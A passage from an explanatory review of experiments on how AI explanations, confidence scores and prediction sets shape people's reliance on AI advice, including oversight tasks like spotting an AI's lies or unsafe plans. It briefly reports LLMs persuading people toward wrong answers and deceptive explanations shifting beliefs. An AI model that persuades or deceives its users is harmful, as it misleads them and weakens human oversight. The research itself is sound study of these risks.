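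The prompt instead asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each of the four options, say how it related to the argument and state its confidence in it. Cohen and colleagues showed the output unedited, so students probably read a comment on the right option even when ChatGPT-5 had chosen another. Students who doubted its choice could use that comment to reconsider the answer. The comments may also have helped by restating dense text. The researchers required students to have adequate English but did not test it.

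Cohen and colleagues had no unaided group, so it isn't clear how much either kind of explanation helped. Two other studies give very different baselines. In a pilot by Bansal and colleagues, crowd workers got 67% of the 20 questions right on their own. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave two LSAT questions labelled as difficult, with five options each, to about 400 crowd workers, who got 36.0% right unaided. If Cohen's students would have scored 67% alone, the expert explanations and the AI's answers together made them worse, and LLM explanations raised their score by about five points. If they would have scored 36%, both groups gained a lot. The true baseline probably lies between the two, since Cohen and colleagues chose harder questions than average but offered only four options.

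### An AI that fails on four questions in ten

The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 60% by choosing which questions to include, without altering any of its answers. This gave students plenty of errors to catch. It also means the errors came from different kinds of selection in different groups.

Claude's 40% error rate on RAVEN was close to its usual rate, since it had missed six of the 16 puzzles in the first experiment. DCNet normally fails on about 12% of puzzles, less than a third of its error rate in the experiment. Students with LLM explanations saw only Claude's answers, while students with probabilities or heatmaps saw only DCNet's. The group with bare answers saw five from each. Cohen and colleagues also picked ten puzzles separately for each aided group. If one group outperformed another, the reason could be the aid, the model, the kind of mistake or the puzzles.

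The selection on LSAT was more extreme. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports that GPT-5 got 98.8% of 1,037 questions right. At that rate, finding four errors would take more than 300 questions. But Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations, which implies that they drew their ten questions from the 20 that Bansal and colleagues had used. If so, ChatGPT-5 missed at least four of those 20. The ChatGPT website may have answered some questions without reasoning first, but Ku found that switching off reasoning lowered accuracy by at most eight percentage points, which would not fully account for the difference.

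Whatever caused them, these errors were unusual, and people may find them easier or harder to spot than a strong model's typical mistakes. The 72.5% is higher than the AI's score only because the AI scored 60%, and it is far below the 98.8% that Ku reports.

### Why the tasks might differ

Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons why LLM explanations did well on LSAT but not on RAVEN. One is that verbal explanations suit verbal tasks better than visual ones. A RAVEN puzzle requires people to keep track of shapes and positions, so they have to turn a verbal explanation back into a picture before they can check it. An LSAT question is already in words, so a verbal explanation can lay out the structure of the argument directly.

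This is plausible, but two of the paper's results show that matching the form of the aid to the task isn't enough. The expert explanations also used words for a verbal task, yet students who read them did slightly worse than students who read Claude's explanations of visual puzzles. The heatmaps were pictures for a visual task, but they did not help significantly more than the answer alone. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the network's score was sensitive to, which is of limited use to someone trying to work out a rule.

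Another possible reason is the quality of the model and its explanations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to the prompt for those puzzles. A model with this weakness may give confused explanations even when its answer is right. ChatGPT-5 was a stronger model, and its task suited LLMs much better.

The probabilities also differed between the tasks. On RAVEN, DCNet often spread its probability over several options, so students could see that its answer was doubtful. On LSAT, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave its answer a very high probability even when the answer was wrong. This could explain why probabilities came first on one task but not the other, even if people think about pictures and words in the same way. Neither model's probabilities had been adjusted to match how often it was right.

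Cohen and colleagues accept that their experiments can't separate these reasons, because the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities all changed together. The prompts also changed, with Claude having to defend one choice and ChatGPT-5 having to comment on all four. Jones and colleagues' work suggests that this could matter a great deal. On the final question in their first experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded participants 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. Those exchanges were entirely verbal, so a verbal format alone did not help people see through a bad argument. The students may have succeeded on LSAT more because they saw the options compared than because the task was verbal.

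## What explanations add to an AI's answer

An explanation can help a person check the AI's answer, for example by pointing to a sentence in a document that settles the question. Checking helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. An explanation can also persuade a person to accept the answer unchecked, because it reads well or sounds expert. People then accept more right and wrong answers alike, so accuracy improves only if the AI is right often enough. On the RAVEN puzzles, students became more confident after reading an explanation but no more accurate, which looks more like persuasion than checking.

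### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice about effort. People check an AI's answer when they expect the benefit to justify the time and concentration required. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if checking it takes less effort than solving the task from scratch.

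As a simplified example, suppose a right answer earns ten cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepts every answer earns eight cents per question on average, while someone who catches and corrects every error earns ten. Checking is therefore worth at most two cents of effort per question. The table also measures effort in cents.

| Task | Effort to solve it alone | Effort to check the explanation | Best choice without the explanation | Best choice with it |
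|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1 | 1 | Solve it | Solve it or check |
| Hard task, clear explanation | 6 | 1 | Accept the answer | Check |
| Hard task, difficult explanation | 6 | 5 | Accept the answer | Accept the answer |

Only the clear explanation of a hard task changes what the person does. Checking the difficult explanation takes less effort than solving the task, but still more than the check is worth. If the AI were right 95% of the time, checking would be worth half a cent, and the person would do best to accept every answer in the table. So some overreliance may be a sensible use of effort, and people have less reason to check an AI as it improves.

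Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in some conditions, also highlighted a path to it. For easy and medium mazes, participants completed 30 test questions, and the AI was wrong on six. Hard mazes took so long that the researchers halved the number of questions.

Explanations reduced overreliance on the hard mazes and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy on them. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was to read and how much a correct answer paid, as the account implies.

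A highlighted path through a maze is unusually easy to check, because a person can trace it and a path to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere. Few real decisions have an explanation that is so easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that this is the main reason explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone.

### Explanations with little to check

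Bansal and colleagues ran one of the best-known early tests of AI explanations. Crowd workers decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered LSAT questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI was a text classifier much weaker than today's LLMs. Seeing its answer and confidence score generally improved the workers' accuracy. Adding explanations didn't improve accuracy further, but it made workers more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

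The cost-benefit account can explain both parts of this result. Reading a short review takes seconds, so highlighting its most important words saves little effort. The LSAT explanations were written in the same style for right and wrong options, so workers had to work through the question to judge them.

The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a similar result for predictions of income and reoffending. People became more accurate when they saw an AI's predictions, but not when they also saw explanations from LIME, a program that estimates which facts mattered most to a prediction.

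Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, used the same two tasks to test whether an LLM could do better. A statistical model made the recommendations and was right on 76% of incomes and 62% of reoffending cases. GPT-4 then wrote an analysis of how each fact in the profile might have contributed to the recommendation. In one case, it wrote that ten years of education made an income above $50,000 less likely.

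Participants practised on five cases with feedback, then decided 15 more. One group saw only the recommendation, a second saw all of GPT-4's analyses at once, and a third saw them one at a time. Among 134 people on the income task and 150 on the reoffending task, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. Each group had 40 to 61 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

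GPT-4's analyses gave people little to check. The claim that less education tends to mean lower pay is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether education outweighs everything else about a particular person. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to support whatever the statistical model recommended, in a prompt that described the aim as enhancing trust in AI advice. GPT-4 could not have reliably spotted the model's mistakes anyway, since its own predictions were right for only 59% of incomes and 56% of reoffending cases.

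In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which analyses each person saw. The algorithm set a target by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would have decided alone. It then picked the analyses most likely to move the person to that target, and stopped when more text would not help. People's accuracy rose significantly and their overreliance fell.

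The algorithm chose arguments for their likely effect on the reader, so it succeeded by persuasion. This approach depends on a target that is more accurate than the AI's recommendation, and Li and colleagues generally found that theirs was.

### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fluent explanations make people accept wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw responses from "Theta", a made-up LLM whose text came mostly from GPT-4o. Theta was right on half of the questions. Its answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

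The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last column applies the accuracy identity to an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would respond to it the same way.

| Response | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy with a 50% AI | Accuracy with a 90% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
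| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated the explanations for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale for how well the response justified its answer.

Explanations increased overreliance, but people who saw them were still slightly more accurate overall than people who saw only the answer, even though Theta was wrong half the time. Their accuracy was 11 points higher on questions that Theta got right and less than five points lower on those it got wrong. The overall gain would be larger with a more accurate AI.

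The recovery rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants already believed. When participants saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right.

People can also use fluent text to mislead others. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

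### Evidence that people can check

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources made people more likely to agree with the AI's right answers and to reject its wrong ones. People opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where links were provided. When there was no explanation, links raised the rejection of wrong answers by ten percentage points. Clicking could account for that increase if about a third of those who clicked rejected a wrong answer because of what they read.

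In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest that such links may help more because the sites look credible than because of what they contain. But if credibility were the only reason, people should also have accepted more wrong answers, and they accepted fewer. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every source an LLM cites.

Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach by letting participants click to open two documents the AI had used, on the same page as its verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. The AI was right on four claims and wrong on the other four. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Participants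 then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Only three of the 208 people never opened any evidence. All three groups were much more likely to use correct verdicts than wrong ones, and the groups did not differ significantly in this. People who were given explanations read less of the evidence, but their decisions were not measurably worse.

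Participants could reject a verdict without having to give their own answer, so overreliance may look lower here than in other experiments. Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true or false. In those trial sessions, people mostly read the documents and ignored the AI, because the evidence was enough to answer the question. The researchers therefore changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

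In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested what happens when people see an AI's evidence but not its verdict. They asked paid online raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of this work or none of it.

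The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on 60.5% of them, while unaided raters averaged 69.3%. The next table compares unaided raters with the groups that had help.

| What raters saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
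| Quotations and reasoning, without a verdict | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |

Raters who saw the quotations but no reasoning or verdict scored 73.3% and were the only group to do significantly better than unaided raters overall. When the assistant was right, they scored 79.3%, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the two unaided figures imply an overall average of about 67%, not the reported 69.3%, so the real gain may be smaller than these two comparisons suggest.

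Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were even more accurate when the assistant was right, at 86%. But they lost so much accuracy when it was wrong that they did no better overall than people without help.

The cost-benefit account helps explain why quotations worked and search results didn't. A list of links leaves most of the checking to the rater, while a quotation of a sentence or two is quick to compare with a claim. Quotations can also help when the assistant's verdict is wrong, because the assistant may have found the right page but misread it.

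By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now made raters significantly less accurate. People who can check facts well by themselves save less effort by using an assistant's quotations. But if the raters had weighed benefits and drawbacks correctly, they would have ignored the full output when it was worse than their own judgement, so they evidently could not always tell when it was worse.

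### Alternatives and opposing arguments

A designer can also try to limit persuasion by presenting a case for more than one answer. Jain and colleagues gave one group two full outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This removed the overreliance that a single full output had caused, but it also removed the benefit, and the raters did about as well as people with no help. They may have ignored the arguments. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which debates between advisers helped only when the debaters knew something that the judge did not.

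In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), raters had an aid called Top-2 assistance on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant, and raters adopted the AI's wrong answer more than half the time.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger study, found a clear loss. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Many items came from work on AI safety, such as deciding whether an AI was lying or whether its planned actions were dangerous. Sampura Research led the project, with one co-author from the UK AI Security Institute.

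The raters worked alone or with one of two aids. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

| Aid | All items | Items the AI got wrong | Items the AI got right |
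|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three answers from Sonnet | From 62.5% to 61.7% | From 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | From 62.5% to 64.5% | From 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed the raters' overall accuracy because large gains and losses cancelled out. Of the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet alone got wrong, raters without help got about 500 right, and raters with its suggestions got about 280 right. Of the roughly 2,580 items that Sonnet got right, raters with its suggestions got about 190 more right than raters without help.

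If those rates stayed the same, Sonnet's suggestions would raise overall accuracy once Sonnet was right on more than about 69% of items, compared with its actual 65.3%. But people would still catch fewer of its errors, which is the purpose of human oversight. People's accuracy on unsafe detailed plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's aid and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

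Raters chose poorly among Sonnet's suggested answers when its preferred answer was wrong but another was right. Of those who picked one of the suggestions, only 11% picked the right one on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about values. Picking at random from the three would have given 33%. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not just deferring to its ranking. They may have found the wrong answer more plausible for the same reasons Sonnet did, or Sonnet may have given more convincing reasons for it.

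On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters had little to do and mostly reviewed its work.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the aids may not have caused all the difference. They also defined "right" and "wrong" by the answers the models gave when working alone, which were not always the answers raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone, but the assistants could not. On one of them, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions.

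Both this study and the DeepMind experiments found that people corrected fewer errors when the AI gave them answers with reasons. The DeepMind raters avoided this when they saw only web evidence, which they could compare with the claim. Shi's raters mostly had the AI's own reasons, which could repeat the mistake behind its answer. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because DeepMind measured individual raters on sentences its assistant was unsure about, while Shi and colleagues measured groups of three on all items.

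### Reasoning that readers can follow

An explanation can expose a mistake if the reader can see that the reasoning fails. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent.

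The researchers did not plant these contradictions, and there were only three, so something else about those questions could explain the result. The explanations were also under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that contradictions may have little effect in long or technical text, where people are less likely to notice them.

Warren and colleagues tested explanations of the AI's uncertainty that listed passages agreeing or disagreeing with the claim. Some participants used these explanations to decide when to trust the AI less, but others found them confusing. The explanations did not significantly reduce participants' use of the AI's wrong verdicts.

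Readers who don't know a subject may also learn from a faulty explanation without noticing the fault. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this with 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. Participants worked without AI, with the AI's advice alone, or with advice and either correct or incorrect explanations. The researchers were particularly interested in cases where correct advice came with an incorrect explanation.

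People shown incorrect explanations did worse both while using the AI and afterwards, when they had to classify buildings alone. They had also picked up faulty rules for telling the styles apart.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on identifying birds, in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, especially among non-experts. It cautions that incorrect explanations may lower accuracy in such experiments by changing how much people trust the AI rather than what they understand. This objection applies less to Spitzer and colleagues' later test, because participants no longer had any AI advice.

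The usual measures of reliance don't count this kind of harm. By those measures, someone who accepts the right style for the wrong reason has relied on the AI appropriately, even if the false rule leads them to misjudge the next building.

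## Showing how sure the AI is

A probability such as "melanoma, 72%" can help people decide which answers to check first. Unlike an explanation, it doesn't give them reasons to weigh, such as what in the photograph points to melanoma. People can't tell from the number alone whether this answer is wrong or, if it is, what the right answer would be.

### What calibration guarantees

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence, and eight are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those ten, but users can't tell from the confidence which two are wrong, because all ten carry the same 80%. A calibrated AI that gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence will still get about 50 wrong.

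The three invented AIs below are each right on eight of ten cases, with an average confidence of 80%.

| AI | Confidence shown | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 100% on six, 50% on four | 6 of 6 and 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| C | 95% on five, 65% on five | 4 of 5 and 4 of 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

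AI A is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which answers to check. With AI B, a person can accept six answers and focus on the other four. AI C looks calibrated on average, but it gave one of its wrong answers 95% confidence.

### Where the number comes from

An image classifier computes a score for each possible class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The skin lesion network produced its probabilities this way, and so did DCNet on the RAVEN puzzles. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that these percentages are not calibrated unless someone adjusts them.

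An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a developer asks it to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D show how strongly it favours each option. For an open question, the developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is true or false, and read the probability it gives to "true".

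A user can also ask an LLM how sure it is. The reply, whether "80%" or "I'm fairly certain", is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. ChatGPT-5's percentages on the LSAT questions were also generated text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found stated confidence less accurate than internal probabilities. Most chatbot users see neither figure and have to judge from the wording of the answer.

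### What readers infer from an LLM's answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge whether an LLM's answer is right. The journal version of their study came out in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). In the two main experiments, 301 US adults each read 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from three models that are now old and weak. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

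The table compares the models' internal probabilities with readers' estimates. "Matched wording" is a simulation described below.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Readers, usual explanation | Readers, matched wording | AUC: model | Readers, usual explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
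| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the models' internal probabilities did this fairly well. Readers also overestimated the two older models. For GPT-4o mini, the difference in calibration error was small.

Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked similar numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, which made the selection harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of the full set, so a reader who expected its normal performance would have looked overconfident. That can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored about 50% on both sets. It also doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

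In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' internal probabilities. Each version came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty.

Readers' confidence also rose with the length of the explanation. It was highest with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), lower with short ones (24 to 34 words), and lowest with a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text didn't help readers spot errors, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

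For the "matched wording" columns, Steyvers and colleagues kept only responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" responses with a probability of 65% or less and "sure" responses with one above 75%. Readers' estimates were better on these answers for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, so the figures are somewhat inflated, but GPT-3.5's average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65. No participant used an assistant whose wording consistently tracked its confidence, and people might learn to rely on such wording more.

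Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't improve on it because they didn't know a better one. Someone who could look the answer up or ask a colleague might have gained much more.

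### Marking doubt inside an answer

A newer experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), compared three ways of showing people an LLM's uncertainty: for individual tokens, for the relations stated in its answer, and for the answer as a whole. Showing it for tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing it for relations or for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

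Marking relations also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of checking for themselves. That is risky because an AI can't flag a wrong claim that it rates as very likely to be right.

Less is known about what happens outside experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations show what users write next, but rarely what they believe or decide. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that standard calibration measures come from classification and miss much of what matters when an AI agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, check its work or ask for help.

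### Learning to correct the AI's confidence

People can adjust for an overconfident AI if they find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people moving dots for one second, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The simulated AI was right half the time.

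| The AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people given it never learned to.

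The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and an ideal observer could have reached 97%. Under those conditions, a constant bias in the AI's confidence does little lasting harm, because people can learn that "90%" means 75%. Practice would not help with AI C above, because its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Also, few real users get feedback after every answer.

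### Noisy photographs without automation bias

Frequent feedback may also explain an unusually good result in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 online workers to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as cat, chair and truck, with AI help on 192 of them. The help was a grid of the 16 categories, where a darker green meant the AI gave that category a higher probability. The grid appeared with the photograph, so people answered only once.

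Each participant worked with one of three versions of VGG-19, an image network from the mid-2010s. One version was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. Participants did better with help from any of the three than without it. Those helped by the least accurate version were also more accurate than it was, which they could not have achieved by copying its answers.

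With the other two versions, people scored close to what they would have scored by copying the AI, so overall accuracy is weaker evidence that they weren't copying. But when participants had low confidence in their answer, they were far more accurate than the AI alone, which tended to do poorly on the same photographs. If they had been deferring to the AI out of uncertainty, their accuracy in these cases should have been closer to the AI's.

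Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also report that people came close to a theoretical maximum, which counts a photograph as solved if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone. In principle, people could exceed this maximum by using the shaded grid to correctly pick the AI's second choice when both first choices were wrong.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the lack of automation bias. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. Participants had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think harder. They also saw the right answer after every photograph, so they could learn when to trust the AI. The experiment didn't vary any of these, so it can't show which mattered.

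The display may be a fourth reason. When the network was unsure, its shading spread over several categories, so participants could see that many of its wrong answers were uncertain. By contrast, the faulty skin lesion probabilities ranked a wrong diagnosis highest and misled even experts. Participants also had to classify four out of five noisy images correctly to enter the study, which excluded people who were bad at the task or not trying.

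### Lists built to contain the right answer

Instead of one answer with a percentage, an AI can show a short list of options that contains the right answer with a chosen frequency. This is a prediction set, and the usual way to build one is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Choose how often the list may miss the right answer. This is the error rate, α. Here it is 10%.
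2. Take n cases with known answers that the AI did not learn from. Here n is 19.
3. For each case, subtract the probability that the AI gave the right answer from 1. A high score means the AI considered the right answer unlikely.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 18th. Suppose it is 0.85.
5. For a new case, list every option whose score is at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

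A longer list means the AI is less sure. If the AI gives a new skin lesion a 55% probability of being a melanoma and 30% of being a harmless mole, and splits the remaining 15% among other diagnoses, the list has two entries. If it gives "harmless mole" 93%, the list has one.

The method works because the new case's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among the old scores. The right answer is on the list if that score is among the lowest 18, which gives a chance of 18 in 20, or 90%. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities make the lists longer. It requires the new cases to resemble the old ones. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the lists could miss the right answer more often on difficult ones.

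A list is harder to act on than a calibrated probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to use a list. A doctor who would take a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 20% can act on a probability of 30%. But if the doctor sees only the list "melanoma or harmless mole", they know that the AI put the chance of melanoma at 15% or more, and can't tell whether it exceeds 20%.

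### Trials of prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on one visual and two verbal tasks, with 50 people in each of nine groups. People worked alone, with the AI's top three options, or with a prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and people were told how often. On one screen, the AI gave a 92% probability that a friendly Reddit comment expressed admiration, approval or optimism, and the right answer was optimism.

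| Task | Accuracy of the AI's first choice | Average length of the set | Sets containing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 83.3% | 1.7 | 94.1% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 67.2% | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 1.8 | 98.2% |

On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with three options. They gained most when the set had only one entry. On the Reddit comments, they scored 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with three options. When the researchers made the sets slightly longer without making them more reliable, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

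On both verbal tasks, however, people would have done better by always giving the AI's first choice. They couldn't, because the lists didn't show which option the AI ranked first. The trial also had no group that saw a single answer, so it shows that a list of varying length works better than a fixed list of three, but not that it works better than the usual single answer.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) made that comparison. In its experiment, 600 people chose one of 1,000 labels for each photograph. Three-quarters of the photographs each person saw were heavily distorted, for example by blur or snow, and the AI had not been calibrated on such images. The table gives people's accuracy overall and on the hardest distorted photographs.

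| Photographs | No advice | First choice | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and distorted, sets averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard and distorted, sets averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Prediction sets had a small advantage overall. The advantage was larger on the hard, distorted photographs, where the AI's first choice was almost always wrong and made people less accurate than no advice. The sets contained the right label for 90% of these photographs, although the guarantee no longer applied. But where the sets averaged 91 labels, people did no better than on their own. On hard photographs without distortion, people were 74% accurate with sets that averaged eight labels and 53% accurate with sets that averaged about 52 labels.

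A stricter design makes people choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this with a design that also let people answer "Other" and pick something else. In the study, 2,751 people classified noisy photographs into 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could answer "Other".

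Forcing people to choose from the list works even though it guarantees a mistake whenever the list lacks the right answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who could choose outside the list corrected fewer errors when it lacked the right answer than they introduced when it contained it. The participants were online workers on a single task, so it is unclear whether professionals would accept such a restriction or do better under it.

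Prediction sets can also help some groups more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that sets usually made people more accurate but widened the accuracy gap between groups on two of three tasks. Making the sets equally reliable for every group made the gaps worse, probably because the AI needs larger sets to be equally reliable for groups it handles badly, and larger sets are less useful.

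### Withholding advice

An AI can also give no advice when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction. Whether this helps depends on how people would have used the advice. Suppose someone doing a two-option task is right 70% of the time alone. When they disagree with the AI, they accept 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the pooled rates from *Beyond AI advice*. Advice then helps them if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Below that, it changes more of their answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so a calibrated AI should give no advice when its confidence is under about 58%.

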